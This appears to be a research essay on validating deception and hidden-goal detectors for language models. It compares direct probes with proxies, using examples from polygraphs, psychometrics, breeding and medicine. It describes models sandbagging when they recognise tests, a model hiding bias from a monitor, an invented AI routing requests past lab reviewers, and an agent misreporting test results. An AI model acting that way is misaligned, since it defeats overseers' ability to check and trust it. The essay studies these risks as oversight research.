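The Gemini 3 Pro result dates from November 2025 and doesn't establish that the frontier models of late 2026 lack these abilities. Balesni and colleagues predicted in 2024 that inability arguments would become harder to make as systems improved. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models can often recognise when they are being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. In all six models that paper examined, a linear probe could distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

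Recognising a test is only part of situational awareness as Google defines it, and it is not evidence of stealth. But a model that recognises tests could fail them selectively. The inability argument is therefore no longer a safe default for frontier models, though a developer could still make it for a particular model with fresh results and good evidence against sandbagging.

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the capability thresholds counts as an acceptable risk. Once a model reaches the threshold for stealth and situational awareness, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk, and may consider the model's propensities as well as the defences against it. At that point, measuring capabilities is no longer enough, and the overseer again needs to know what the model is inclined to do.

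### Cost, examples and access

Shah and Farquhar write that alignment tests that hold up against a deceptive model would be hugely important but seem "very intractable". They also favour approximate measurements of difficult concepts, because these let people cheaply and transparently make decisions that would otherwise need an expert. For instance, they helped develop an index of overall AI capability that combines many benchmarks and can help identify which models most need assessment.

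A test that is easy to run can also show which models need a more elaborate one. In Google's tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges that each test a single skill. This exceeded an alert threshold, but the model then solved none of 13 more realistic challenges that simulate complete attacks. Passing the first set meant only that the model needed a closer look. If it had failed, there would have been little reason for alarm.

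Another advantage of some proxies is that researchers can compare them with something closer to the target. Google's biology and chemistry questions cover knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for causing harm, and Google acknowledges that such evaluations are often highly uncertain proxies. It therefore also considered early results from a randomised trial of laboratory work, in which some novices had help from language models and others had only the internet.

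Examples of behaviour are also plentiful. One group of outside testers ran about 75,000 prompts on Gemini 3 Pro, on topics such as extremism, while *AuditBench* contains 56 models with known hidden behaviours. A detector that made no mistakes on 56 independent cases could still have a true error rate of about 5%, compared with 0.004% after 75,000 such cases. But thousands of labelled replies can validate a detector of harmful replies without showing whether its results correlate with hidden goals. Testing that correlation requires models known to have hidden goals, and these are as scarce for testing a text-based proxy as for testing a probe.

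A simpler argument is about access. Customers and academics can usually send prompts to a commercial model but can't read its activations, so they have to work with the text and the model's other behaviour, however much information the activations contain.

### A strong and lasting correlation

Anyone who relies on behaviour as a proxy for a hidden goal has to assume that models with the goal behave differently from models without it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, treats this as a problem of identifiability, that is, whether the available observations could ever settle the question. Bayes' theorem shows what is at stake:

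odds of a hidden goal after the test = odds before × P(behaviour | hidden goal) / P(behaviour | no hidden goal).

Suppose a model with a hidden goal behaves impeccably whenever it recognises a test, and an ordinary model does too. Both are then equally likely to pass a test they recognise, so passing any number of these tests doesn't change the odds that a model has a hidden goal.

For an inability argument, the condition has to be necessary. Balesni and colleagues point out that a malicious person could fine-tune a model to insert vulnerabilities into important software, even if the model could never have devised such a plan itself. The inability must also last. *Safety Cases* requires that a system remain incapable as it learns or as people modify it during deployment.

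The comparison with EEGs depends on the same kind of stability. Doctors can rely on patterns found in earlier patients because human brains change very little from one decade to the next. But developers replace their models within months, and a correlate that works in one model may not work in the next. Google warns that even the readability of a model's chain of thought may be fragile.

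## The case that every available detector is a proxy

Sceptics doubt that anyone can yet tell direct measurement from a proxy, which the arguments for both approaches assume is possible. A detector that flags lies in an experiment might respond to the lies themselves or to something that accompanied them, and they think researchers don't yet have the examples needed to find out which. Calling every available detector a proxy slightly overstates this view, because some detector may already respond to deception itself. But an overseer has to treat it as a proxy until someone can show that it does.

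### The polygraph

Lie detection in humans has long had this problem. A polygraph records bodily processes such as heart rate during questioning, and an examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. In one common format, the examiner mixes questions about a crime with comparison questions that make most people uneasy, such as whether they ever stole from someone who trusted them. In theory, guilty people react more strongly to the questions about the crime, and innocent people react at least as strongly to the comparison questions.

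*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the evidence by the US National Research Council, found that the fear of being judged deceptive tends to affect polygraph readings. But truthful people can feel that fear too, and there is some evidence that truthful people whom others believe to be guilty react the way examiners expect liars to. So the polygraph measures bodily arousal, which has causes other than lying.

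The National Research Council reviewed 57 studies and concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident detect lies at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least among people who haven't learned to beat the test. Most of these studies used mock crimes, however, so a good result shows that the test works for people like the participants in a situation like the experiment. Government agencies wanted to find spies, who have strong reasons to learn countermeasures and rarely take part in research. The Council argued that confidence in the test for such cases requires both accuracy figures and a well-supported theory of how deception produces the reading, which polygraph researchers had not developed.

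AI researchers have a similar gap in their evidence. They can instruct a model to lie, but they have no confirmed example of the case they worry about, a capable model that deceives people in pursuit of its own goals. They do have one big advantage over polygraph examiners, because they can run the same model thousands of times and change one detail of its situation each time.

### Three ways to mislabel an example

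Smith and colleagues describe three reasons why researchers may wrongly label an example as deceptive or honest.

Behaviour that looks like a strategy may be a learned habit. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model read the summaries and decided on the loans. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds more critically, which the monitor didn't detect. It may have planned to conceal the information, but Smith and colleagues consider it more likely, in such a narrow task, that training simply led the model to associate harsher words with some nationalities.

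One way to find out is to change the circumstances. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door.

The model may also be playing a role. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty in language models, casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After an incident that only the agent knows about, the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but it wrote the answer as fiction, describing how the agent snapped to attention with adrenaline in his veins. MASK would label this dishonest, but perhaps the model, like an actor saying the same line on stage, wasn't trying to fool anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked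 Gemini 2.5 Pro who would be most likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it very often guessed an AI researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real users. They concede that a model may not consider how realistic a scenario is until asked.

Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. Researchers often establish a belief in one conversation and count a contradictory statement in another as a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They doubt that it was just following instructions, because telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. After a MASK scenario, by contrast, Gemini almost always identified itself correctly when invited to stop role-playing. If Gemini believed it was Qwen, its answer was mistaken but honest, and a detector would be right not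 to flag it, even though this would be scored as a miss.

All three ambiguities arise because nobody can observe beliefs and goals. We usually infer what people or animals believe from what they do and what they want. A dog that heads for an unattended plate presumably believes there is food on it, because we can assume it wants food. We can't assume what a language model wants, so we have to guess its beliefs and goals together. In an ordinary conversation the model also only writes, so we can catch it contradicting itself but not acting contrary to what it says.

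### Finding better examples

Smith and colleagues examine five ways around these problems. Four keep strategic deception as the target, and one replaces it with knowing falsehood.

Researchers could take their labels from the chain of thought. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, there is little doubt about the label, and Smith and colleagues accept this method for current models. But the method labels any deception the model doesn't write about as honest, so a detector that responds only to written scheming would get a perfect score. Future models might also reason without writing anything legible, either because they can do more within a single step of computation or because they encode their reasoning.

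Researchers could also train a model to hold a known belief and to lie about it. But ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does, and may produce only an automatic response. Training on documents that present a claim as fact sometimes implants the belief and sometimes doesn't, particularly if the claim is implausible. And if the model then learns to deny the belief convincingly, researchers can no longer use its answers to check that the belief is there.

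Smith and colleagues suggest using beliefs that affect more than the model's answers about them, and Cooney and colleagues later did this. For instance, their model that believes the user is female uses feminine verb and adjective forms when it translates a sentence about going to the bakery into French. Most researchers have had weaker evidence of what their models believe. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Many published results on lie detectors, both good and bad, are therefore hard to interpret.

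Even the improved models have a limitation that Cooney and colleagues call circularity. Showing that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can build test cases only from lies that some method can expose. A detector could do well on these cases and still miss lies that no current method can expose.

A third possibility is to study models at work, for example as programming agents, where their actions might contradict their statements. Smith and colleagues are fairly optimistic about this. But real tasks also allow more innocent explanations for such contradictions, and current models may not deceive strategically in these settings.

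The last option is to train detectors on simple lies and hope that they generalise. Smith and colleagues object that nobody could tell whether this had worked, and a developer would want to know before withdrawing a model because of a detector's reading. They don't claim that the approach will fail.

### Whether deception has a location

Even with better labels, a detector might have nothing to find. We use "believes" and "intends" to predict what a whole system will do, and these descriptions can be accurate even if no single part of the system corresponds to the belief or intention. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined a visitor who has seen a university's buildings and then asks where the university is. The visitor has already seen it, because the university is the way those parts are organised. Someone who searches a network for its deception might be making the same mistake.

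Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that works by searching through possible moves. It may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, and its opponents can plan for this. But the program needs no component that represents discovered attacks, since each one can emerge separately from the search. Smith and colleagues use the example only to show that a predictable pattern of behaviour need not have a common internal cause, and they don't think that language models work in exactly this way.

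Some such descriptions do have an internal counterpart. Researchers have found a direction in some models' activations that reliably makes the model refuse a request, so "the model has decided to refuse" corresponds to something they can measure. Whether deception is more like refusal or the discovered attack is an empirical question. Even without a dedicated deception component, a probe could work if deceptive cases left some regular trace, but checking for that trace would again require correctly labelled cases.

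Some alignment researchers deny that deceptiveness is a simple property of thoughts. In their view, an AI deceives people because doing so would in fact help it achieve its aims, and a system that is good at noticing useful facts will tend to notice this one.

Suppose an AI sends instructions for experiments to a biology lab, and its developers have trained it to abandon any thought of deceiving them. Long instructions are delayed because staff review them first. The AI cannot think about getting around the staff, but it has a general habit of translating difficult problems into abstract form, so it turns the delays into a search over a network of points and weighted links. The solution is to send about a dozen small requests and then submit the long one on a particular weekday. This gets the instructions past the reviewers, although no step in the reasoning looked like a plan to deceive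 anyone. The developers can't simply train away the habit, because the AI needs it for its other work.

This scenario is invented, and its details are improbable. It poses a serious problem for detecting deceptive *thoughts*, but it doesn't rule out every detector. In it, some points in the AI's network represent staff members, and the weights record how carefully each person checks the AI's work. A tool that tracked what the AI had learned about its reviewers might therefore raise an alarm. But that information is only a correlate of deception, since an honest AI could have it too. If deception works this way, a proxy may be the best detector anyone can build.

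### Validation without a gold standard

Psychologists faced a similar problem with traits such as anxiety, which they couldn't observe and had no perfect test for. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explained how to validate a measure anyway. A *construct* is an attribute that researchers postulate to explain what they observe. To show that a test measures a construct, they need a theory that connects it to many observable things. They then check whether the test scores behave as the theory predicts.

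In one of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores also correlate 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their friends, and 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt their thinking, ambition would hardly explain the results. If the scores are also unrelated to social class and career aims, the researchers can fairly safely reject ambition. None of these correlations is high and each of the other measures is flawed, so the case for anxiety depends on the whole pattern, including the lack of correlation with class and career aims.

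Researchers could test a deception detector the same way. Its score should rise when a model has an incentive to mislead the user, and fall when the incentive disappears but the wording stays the same. It should respond to misleading statements that are literally true, but not to dialogue the model writes for a villain. Like the correlation with social class, experiments showing that detectors respond to surface features are useful because they test a rival explanation.

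This answers part of the sceptics' case. Smith and colleagues ask for examples with trustworthy labels, but a measure can become better than the labels first used to check it. Cronbach and Meehl describe how this happened with temperature. People first judged heat by touch, and they took mercury seriously because its expansion roughly matched what they felt. The thermometer then proved more consistent than touch. For instance, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Eventually the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands, and people no longer check thermometers by touch. Imperfect labels for deception could be a similar starting point if researchers use several kinds with different weaknesses. French grammar and the chain of thought are two such checks on a model's belief about its user.

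But AI detectors lack much of what makes thermometers reliable. Materials melt at stable temperatures, whereas a model's apparent beliefs can change with a sentence in its prompt. No theory explains deception in language models the way kinetic theory explains temperature. Researchers must also agree on what they are measuring. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if one person uses "aggressiveness" to mean open attacks and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces one of them won't convince the other. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations, so the construct validity of many popular measures remains unknown.

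### From deception to knowing falsehood

The main reply to the sceptics is to choose an easier target. Hollinsworth and colleagues try to detect only knowing falsehoods. They say this avoids many, but not all, of the problems Smith and colleagues raised. Researchers no longer have to establish what the model wanted or what effect it hoped to have on the user.

Researchers still have to establish what the model believes. One criterion Hollinsworth and colleagues use for belief in a statement is that the model has learned to predict some body of training text well, and could have done so only by taking the statement to be true. This gives researchers a basis for the label besides the model's own answers. It is less helpful when a belief changes during a conversation.

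One of the five workarounds Smith and colleagues had considered was to target lies instead of strategic deception, and they found that versions of all three labelling problems return. A model trained to give a wrong answer after a trigger phrase may know that the answer is wrong, or may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. It is also unclear whether a line of fiction counts as false. These problems are milder for simple facts in ordinary conversations, and lies about such facts are much easier to collect than strategic deception. On balance, targeting lies makes it more feasible to validate a detector, though only for detecting lies.

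Some deception involves no lie. For example, a programming agent that ran one test out of fifty could report that every test it ran had passed. It could also delete a file and leave that out of its report. A perfect lie detector would miss both cases because neither report contains a false statement. It would also miss a model that tells users whatever they want to hear without keeping track of whether it is true.

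Follow-up questions can expose some of these cases. An overseer can ask the agent how many tests it ran and whether it deleted anything. If the agent knows the answer, it has to confess, refuse to answer, or tell a lie that the detector might catch. Smith and colleagues themselves suggest such questioning. It works only if the overseer thinks of the right question, and general questions such as "Did you mislead me?" leave room for honest disagreement about what counts as misleading.

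Questioning a model doesn't help if the model doesn't know the answer. The AI in the biology lab could truthfully deny that it had meant to avoid its reviewers, and a model could truthfully deny having a misaligned goal it isn't aware of. Cooney and colleagues suggest that the most dangerous models may have to be aware of their goals, since a model that pursues a complicated plan across many conversations without being caught probably needs to keep track of what it is trying to achieve. But they still consider direct auditing for undesired goals an important part of any safety regime.

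## How accurate a direct detector must be

Suppose an overseer has a direct but noisy detector of the target, and a proxy that precisely measures some correlate of it. Three correlations determine which has the higher validity: *a*, the validity of the direct detector; *r*, the correlation between the correlate and the target; and *b*, the accuracy of the proxy, meaning how closely its reading follows the correlate.

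If we put every quantity on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and assume straight-line relations, then

correlate = r × target + first error

proxy reading = b × correlate + second error.

Substituting the first line into the second gives

proxy reading = r·b × target + (b × first error + second error).

If neither error has anything to do with the target, the proxy's validity is r·b. The direct detector therefore has the higher validity when

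a > r·b.

The first error is unrelated to the target by construction, but the second is unrelated to it only if the proxy's reading depends on the target solely through the correlate.

The proxy's validity cannot exceed *r*, because *b* cannot exceed 1. Measuring the correlate better can bring the validity closer to *r* but not above it. In the earlier example where half of all models had the ability to deceive, *r* was 0.23, so even a fairly weak direct detector could have a higher validity than a perfect test of the ability.

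The more closely the correlate is related to the property, the more accurate the direct detector must be. If a = 0.5, r = 0.7 and b = 0.9, the proxy's validity is 0.63, well above the direct detector's 0.5. (These numbers are illustrative, as are all the validities and error rates for AI detectors below.) The direct detector would need a validity above 0.63 to beat this proxy, and above 0.7 to beat it however accurately people measured the correlate.

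### The same rule in breeding

Animal and plant breeders have the same choice. A breeder who wants heavier salmon cares about the genes a fish will pass on. The combined effect of those genes on weight is the fish's *breeding value*. Nobody can observe this value directly, and the fish's own weight is a noisy sign of it because food and water also affect weight. The *heritability* of a trait, written h², is the share of its variation that comes from differences in breeding value. Its square root, h, is the correlation between the trait and the breeding value.

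So weighing the fish is a direct measurement with a = h for weight. Measuring its length instead is a proxy, with b = h for length. The correlation *r* is then the *genetic correlation*, which is the correlation between the breeding values for the two traits. Walsh (2018), in *Lecture 6*, gives the progress per generation from selecting on a proxy trait Y, relative to selecting on the wanted trait X, as

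(i_Y × r × h_Y) / (i_X × h_X).

Here *i* is the selection intensity, how far the chosen parents are above average in standard deviations. If the breeder can select equally strongly on either trait, the intensities cancel, and direct selection works better when h_X > r × h_Y, which is the threshold given above.

*Genetic Correlation*, a lecture from the University of New England in Australia, works through three versions of the salmon example. The heritability of length is 0.16 in all three, so b = 0.4.

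| Heritability of weight | Genetic correlation | Direct, a | Proxy, r·b | Progress from selecting on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 27% more |
| 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 39% less |
| 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 80% less |

The proxy does better only in the first row, where weight is a poor guide to the genes for weight and the genes for the two traits are nearly the same. Jansen, Calus and Wientjes (2026), in *Methods to detect selection history in a population under ongoing directional selection*, simulated a pig-breeding programme in which the direct measure and the proxy are about equally accurate. The target trait has a heritability of 0.05, which gives a direct accuracy of 0.22. The proxy trait has a heritability of 0.1 and a genetic correlation of 0.7 with the target, which also gives 0.22. They consider a correlation of 0.4 more realistic, which would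 lower the proxy's accuracy to 0.13.

The geneticist D. S. Falconer studied a version of this problem in which breeders select animals in one environment to improve their performance in another. He thought the indirect route could produce more progress but probably seldom would, and said that only the expectation of a great increase in heritability would justify it. He later treated the superiority of direct selection as a long-established principle, confirmed by many experiments, in *Selection in different environments*. This evidence comes from livestock and crops, where the "proxy" is often the same trait measured somewhere else, so it is of little help in judging how closely any particular correlate tracks deception.

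The intensities in Walsh's formula matter when one measurement can be made on more candidates than the other. Walsh's example is a trait that breeders can measure in only one sex, with a proxy they can measure in both. An overseer could be in the same position if she can run only the proxy on everything. Suppose she wants the 100 most suspicious of 10,000 transcripts and can run the direct detector on only 1,000 of them. With the proxy she selects the top 1%, an intensity of about 2.67. With the direct detector she selects the top 10%, an intensity of about 1.75. If the proxy's validity is 0.5, the direct detector needs a validity of about 0.76 to find equally suspicious transcripts.

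Foresters accept a less accurate reading for this kind of reason. Greaves, Borralho and colleagues (1996), in *Use of a Pilodyn for the indirect selection of basic density*, measured the wood of 600 eucalyptus trees both directly, by cutting a disk from the trunk, and with a Pilodyn, a hand tool that drives a pin into the tree. The pin goes deeper into less dense wood. The disk measurements had a heritability of 0.73 and the pin depths 0.60, and the genetic correlation between the two was −0.92. Ignoring the sign, the rule gives 0.85 for the disks and 0.71 for the pin. A breeder who uses the Pilodyn therefore makes about a sixth less progress per generation, but doesn't have to cut up any trees.

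### Repeated readings

An overseer can often take more than one reading and average them. For a detector with validity *v*, the variance in its readings that reflects the target, divided by the variance that is error, is

s = v² / (1 − v²).

Averaging *n* readings with independent errors multiplies s by *n*, because the errors partly cancel while the target's contribution stays the same. The validity of the average is √(n·s / (1 + n·s)). A direct detector with a = 0.5 has s = 1/3, so averaging four readings raises s to 4/3 and validity to 0.76.

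Averaging helps the proxy much less. Four readings raise its accuracy on the correlate from 0.9 to 0.97, but its validity only from 0.63 to 0.68. The remaining error comes from the gap between the correlate and the target, which is the same in every reading.

| Readings averaged | Direct detector (a = 0.5) | Proxy (r = 0.7, b = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
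| 4 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Dairy breeders, for example, want to select against mastitis, an inflammation of the udder that is one of the most costly diseases of dairy cows. They can record cases of the disease directly, or they can use a proxy, the number of body cells in the milk, which increases when the udder is inflamed. *Genetics of animal health and disease in cattle*, by Berry, Bermingham and colleagues, reports average heritabilities of 0.04 for mastitis and 0.11 for the cell count, and a genetic correlation of about 0.70 between them. With a single record per animal, these figures make the proxy slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.23 with genetic susceptibility to mastitis, compared with 0.20 for the direct record.

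But breeders judge a bull by his daughters, and he can have hundreds. Walsh (2016) gives the accuracy of an average over *n* offspring as √(n / (n + k)), where k = (4 − h²)/h². With the figures for mastitis, recording the disease becomes more accurate than counting cells once a bull has 26 daughters with records. With 100 daughters, the accuracy is 0.71 for recording the disease and 0.60 for counting cells. Berry and colleagues point out that enough records can bring accuracy close to 1 even for traits with low heritability. They also cite a long-running Norwegian experiment in which researchers selected bulls on mastitis itself. After five generations, fewer than 5% of cows in the selected line had the disease, compared with over 25% in lines bred for higher production.

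Daughters are useful because their errors are largely independent. Each inherits a different half of her father's genes and has her own history of infections. Repeated runs of a probe lack this independence. Running it twice on one transcript produces the same score, since it applies the same formula to the same activations. An overseer could ask the model the same question in different words, which would produce new activations, but the probe would still have the same weights. If its training examples happened to make it respond to apologetic phrasing, it will do so every time.

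If two readings of the same case correlate at *c*, averaging more readings raises validity only up to a/√c. With independent errors, c equals a², so the limit is 1. If a = 0.5 and c = 0.9, the limit is 0.53, and the direct detector never matches the proxy in the table, however many readings the overseer takes. Pilodyn readings on the same tree also correlate at 0.90, and Greaves and colleagues concluded that two per tree were enough. Further readings would measure the pin depth in that tree more precisely but add almost no information about its density.

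This limit is the validity of whatever the detector measures consistently. If a probe's readings agree closely with one another but only loosely with the target, its validity therefore has a ceiling below 1, just as a proxy's does. That pattern is a reason to think the probe is measuring a correlate of the target.

The overseer has to change more than the wording to get errors that are closer to independent. She could ask about different consequences of the suspected lie, or use probes that researchers trained on different kinds of lies. Even these might share some errors, for instance if researchers labelled role-play as lying in every training set.

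### Using both detectors

The overseer can use both detectors together if she is able to run both. If their errors are independent, their ratios s add. A direct detector with validity 0.8 has s = 1.78, and a proxy with validity 0.6 has s = 0.56. Together they have s = 2.34, which corresponds to a validity of 0.84, a modest gain over 0.8. If the direct detector had a validity of 0.95, the same proxy would raise it to only 0.953.

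The best way to combine the two readings is to add them with weights proportional to v/(1 − v²). If v is 0.8 for the direct reading and 0.6 for the proxy, the direct reading gets 2.4 times the proxy's weight. The proxy's share of the weight shrinks toward zero as *a* approaches 1, but reaches zero only when *a* = 1. Likewise, Berry and colleagues point out that breeders gain by recording mastitis even when they already have the cell counts, because the genetic correlation between the two is 0.70, which is high but less than 1.

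Breeders call such a weighted sum a *selection index*. Hazel (1943), in *The Genetic Basis for Constructing Selection Indexes*, remarks that the idea of one yardstick for the merit of an animal is probably almost as old as breeding. The general solution, as Lin (1978) states it, is

weights = P⁻¹ × G × values.

P is a table of how the measurements vary together, G describes how the breeding values vary together, and the values are how much the breeder cares about each trait. Since P includes the correlations between measurements, the formula also covers detectors that share errors. If the proxy only repeats the direct reading with added noise, as Ben repeated Anna's report on the sprinkler, its weight is zero even though the direct detector is imperfect. If the two share more error than that, the proxy's weight is negative. For example, if the direct detector has a validity of 0.8, the proxy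 has a validity of 0.6, and their readings correlate at 0.9, the best index subtracts part of the proxy's reading, because a high proxy score for a given direct reading mostly indicates shared error.

Lin also notes that an index need not contain the wanted trait at all. An overseer without a direct detector could combine several proxies to get past the ceiling. The proxies need to work through different correlates, because two that read the same one can never exceed *r* together. If two proxies each have a validity of 0.63, work through different correlates and have unrelated errors, their combined validity is 0.75.

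### If the proxy has other links to the target

The product r·b depends on the assumption that the proxy is connected to the target only through the correlate. Without it, knowing *r* and *b* gives only a range for the proxy's validity:

r·b ± √((1 − r²)(1 − b²)).

If both correlations are 0.7, the end-to-end correlation could be anywhere from −0.02 to 1 (0.49 ± 0.51). It is certain to be positive only if r² + b² is greater than 1, and here the sum is 0.98.

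Langford, Schwertman and Owens (2001) found a real example in the baseball statistics of New York Yankees players with more than 300 turns at bat in a season, as Good Morning America recounted. Players with more base hits tended to have more triples and more home runs, yet triples and home runs were negatively correlated. Triples probably depend on speed and home runs on strength, and either will bring a player more hits. *Correlation is Not (Always) Transitive* gives a numerical example in which two variables have correlations of 0.68 and 0.70 with a third, but their correlation with each other is −0.05, too small to distinguish from zero.

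The same could happen to a text monitor. Suppose one study finds that its scores correlate at 0.7 with evasive wording, and another finds that evasive wording correlates at 0.7 with lying. The monitor might respond mainly to politeness, while liars are evasive mainly by being vague. Its scores could then be unrelated to lying, even though both studies were right. Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, worked out which pairs of correlations from separate studies guarantee a third correlation of a given size. To guarantee a correlation of at least 0.5 between the monitor's scores and lying, two equally strong links would each have to be about 0.87.

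Such failures require the parts that don't overlap to be negatively correlated. *When is correlation transitive?* argues that for "generic" variables, positive correlations tend to carry over even when nothing guarantees it. The product r·b is the midpoint of the range, so it is a sensible first guess for someone who knows nothing else about the proxy.

The assumption can fail in the proxy's favour too. In the example with *r* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.9, the proxy's validity could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.94, so it might do worse than the direct detector with *a* = 0.5 or exceed its supposed ceiling of 0.7. A monitor built to score evasive wording might also respond to contradictions in a made-up story, so the lie would affect its score in a second way. Researchers who have labelled lies should therefore measure the proxy's validity against those lies rather than multiply two correlations from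 different sources. They need *r* and *b* separately only to find out whether a better measurement of the correlate would help.

### Rare cases and false alarms

When deception is rare, error rates are more informative than a correlation coefficient. Suppose an overseer has 10,000 transcripts, 10 of which are deceptive. The direct detector flags 70% of the deceptive transcripts and 1% of the harmless ones, while the proxy flags 90% of the deceptive transcripts and 5% of the harmless ones. *Precision* is the share of flagged transcripts that are deceptive.

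| Rule for flagging | Deceptive transcripts caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct detector flags it | 7 | 100 | 6.5% |
| Proxy flags it | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| Both flag it, independent errors | 6.3 | 5 | 56% |

The proxy catches more of the deception but produces five times as many false alarms. Both detectors have low precision because there are 999 harmless transcripts for every deceptive one. Even the probe that did well on the two denying models would have only 3% precision here.

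The odds form of Bayes' theorem gives the same results more quickly. The *likelihood ratio* of a flag is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, which is 70 for the direct detector and 18 for the proxy. The odds start at 1 to 999 and rise to 70 to 999 after a flag from the direct detector, or 18 to 999 after one from the proxy. If both raise a flag and their errors are independent, the ratios multiply to 1,260, which makes the odds slightly better than even.

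When a detector doesn't flag a transcript, the ratio is the share of deceptive transcripts it misses divided by the share of harmless ones it clears. This is 0.30 for the direct detector and 0.11 for the proxy. Because the proxy's ratio is lower, a missing flag from the proxy is stronger evidence that a transcript is harmless, although a flag from the direct detector is stronger evidence of deception.

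The choice also depends on how common deception is. If half of the transcripts were deceptive, the proxy would be right 92.5% of the time and the direct detector 84.5%, and their verdicts would have correlations with the truth of 0.85 and 0.72. With 10 deceptive transcripts in 10,000, the same error rates give correlations of 0.12 for the proxy and 0.21 for the direct detector. The direct detector does better here because nearly all the mistakes at low base rates are false alarms, and it raises fewer of them. A researcher who compares detectors on a balanced set of lies and honest statements could pick the wrong one for a setting where lies are rare.

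### What misses and reviews cost

If someone reviews every flagged transcript and always recognises deception, the direct detector leads to 107 reviews and misses 3 deceptive transcripts, while the proxy leads to 509 reviews and misses 1. Switching to the proxy therefore prevents 2 misses but adds about 402 reviews, which is worthwhile if preventing a miss is worth more than about 201 reviews. At £20 per review, a miss would have to cost more than about £4,000. An overseer looking for small exaggerations in progress reports would prefer the direct detector, and one looking for sabotage of a safety-critical system would prefer the proxy.

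If she can run both, she can sort the transcripts into four groups. The figures again assume independent errors.

| Flags | Transcripts | Deceptive ones among them | Chance that one is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 11 | 6.3 | 56% |
| Direct detector only | 96 | 0.7 | 0.73% |
| Proxy only | 497 | 2.7 | 0.54% |
| Neither | 9,396 | 0.3 | 0.003% |

A transcript is worth reviewing if the chance that it is deceptive, times the harm of missing a deception, exceeds the effort of a review. Transcripts that both detectors flag are worth reviewing once a miss is as bad as about two reviews. The threshold is 137 reviews for transcripts that only the direct detector flags, 184 for those that only the proxy flags, and roughly 31,000 for those that neither flags. If a miss is as bad as 50 reviews, the overseer should therefore review only transcripts that both detectors flag, and if it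 is as bad as 1,000, she should review any transcript with a flag. Using the direct detector alone is best only between 137 and 184. Using the proxy alone is never best, because a transcript that only the direct detector flags is more likely to be deceptive than one that only the proxy flags.

If the direct detector takes a lot of resources to run, the overseer can run the proxy on all 10,000 transcripts and the direct detector only on the 509 that the proxy flags. This identifies the same 11 transcripts as running both on all 10,000.

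All of this depends heavily on the false alarms being independent. Suppose both detectors react to villains' dialogue in stories that a model writes, and the proxy flags every harmless transcript that the direct detector flags. The two then share 100 false alarms instead of 5, and the precision of a double flag drops from 56% to about 6%. The overseer can check for this without any confirmed cases of deception by running both detectors on transcripts she knows are harmless. Among 10,000 of these, independent detectors would both flag about 5. If they both flag 60, the second flag adds much less evidence than its likelihood ratio would indicate.

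## When a correlation stops holding

The rule that a direct detector beats a proxy when a > r·b assumes that *r*, the correlation between the correlate and the target, is fixed. But overseers can change *r* by training new models, picking the ones with the best scores, or penalising the misbehaviour they can see. Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades because they often have to judge a drug before they know whether it saves lives.

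### Substitute endpoints in medicine

A trial that waits for patients to die can take many years, so researchers would rather measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour. They call this a *surrogate endpoint*. In the 1980s they usually justified one by showing that it correlated well with the outcome they cared about.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a much stricter standard in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). The surrogate has to capture the whole relationship between the treatment and the true outcome. In simplified form, his criterion is

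P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

Prentice requires the surrogate to screen off the treatment from the outcome, which means the treatment can affect the outcome only by changing the surrogate. He also requires the surrogate to carry some information about the outcome.

The criterion is hard to meet. Prentice discusses whether "advanced breast cancer" could stand in for death from breast cancer in trials of screening. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without the diagnosis have almost no risk of dying from the disease. It also has to be strict enough that, among women with the diagnosis, screened and unscreened women are equally likely to die. Broadening the definition makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder.

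A surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared. Prentice expects that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol.

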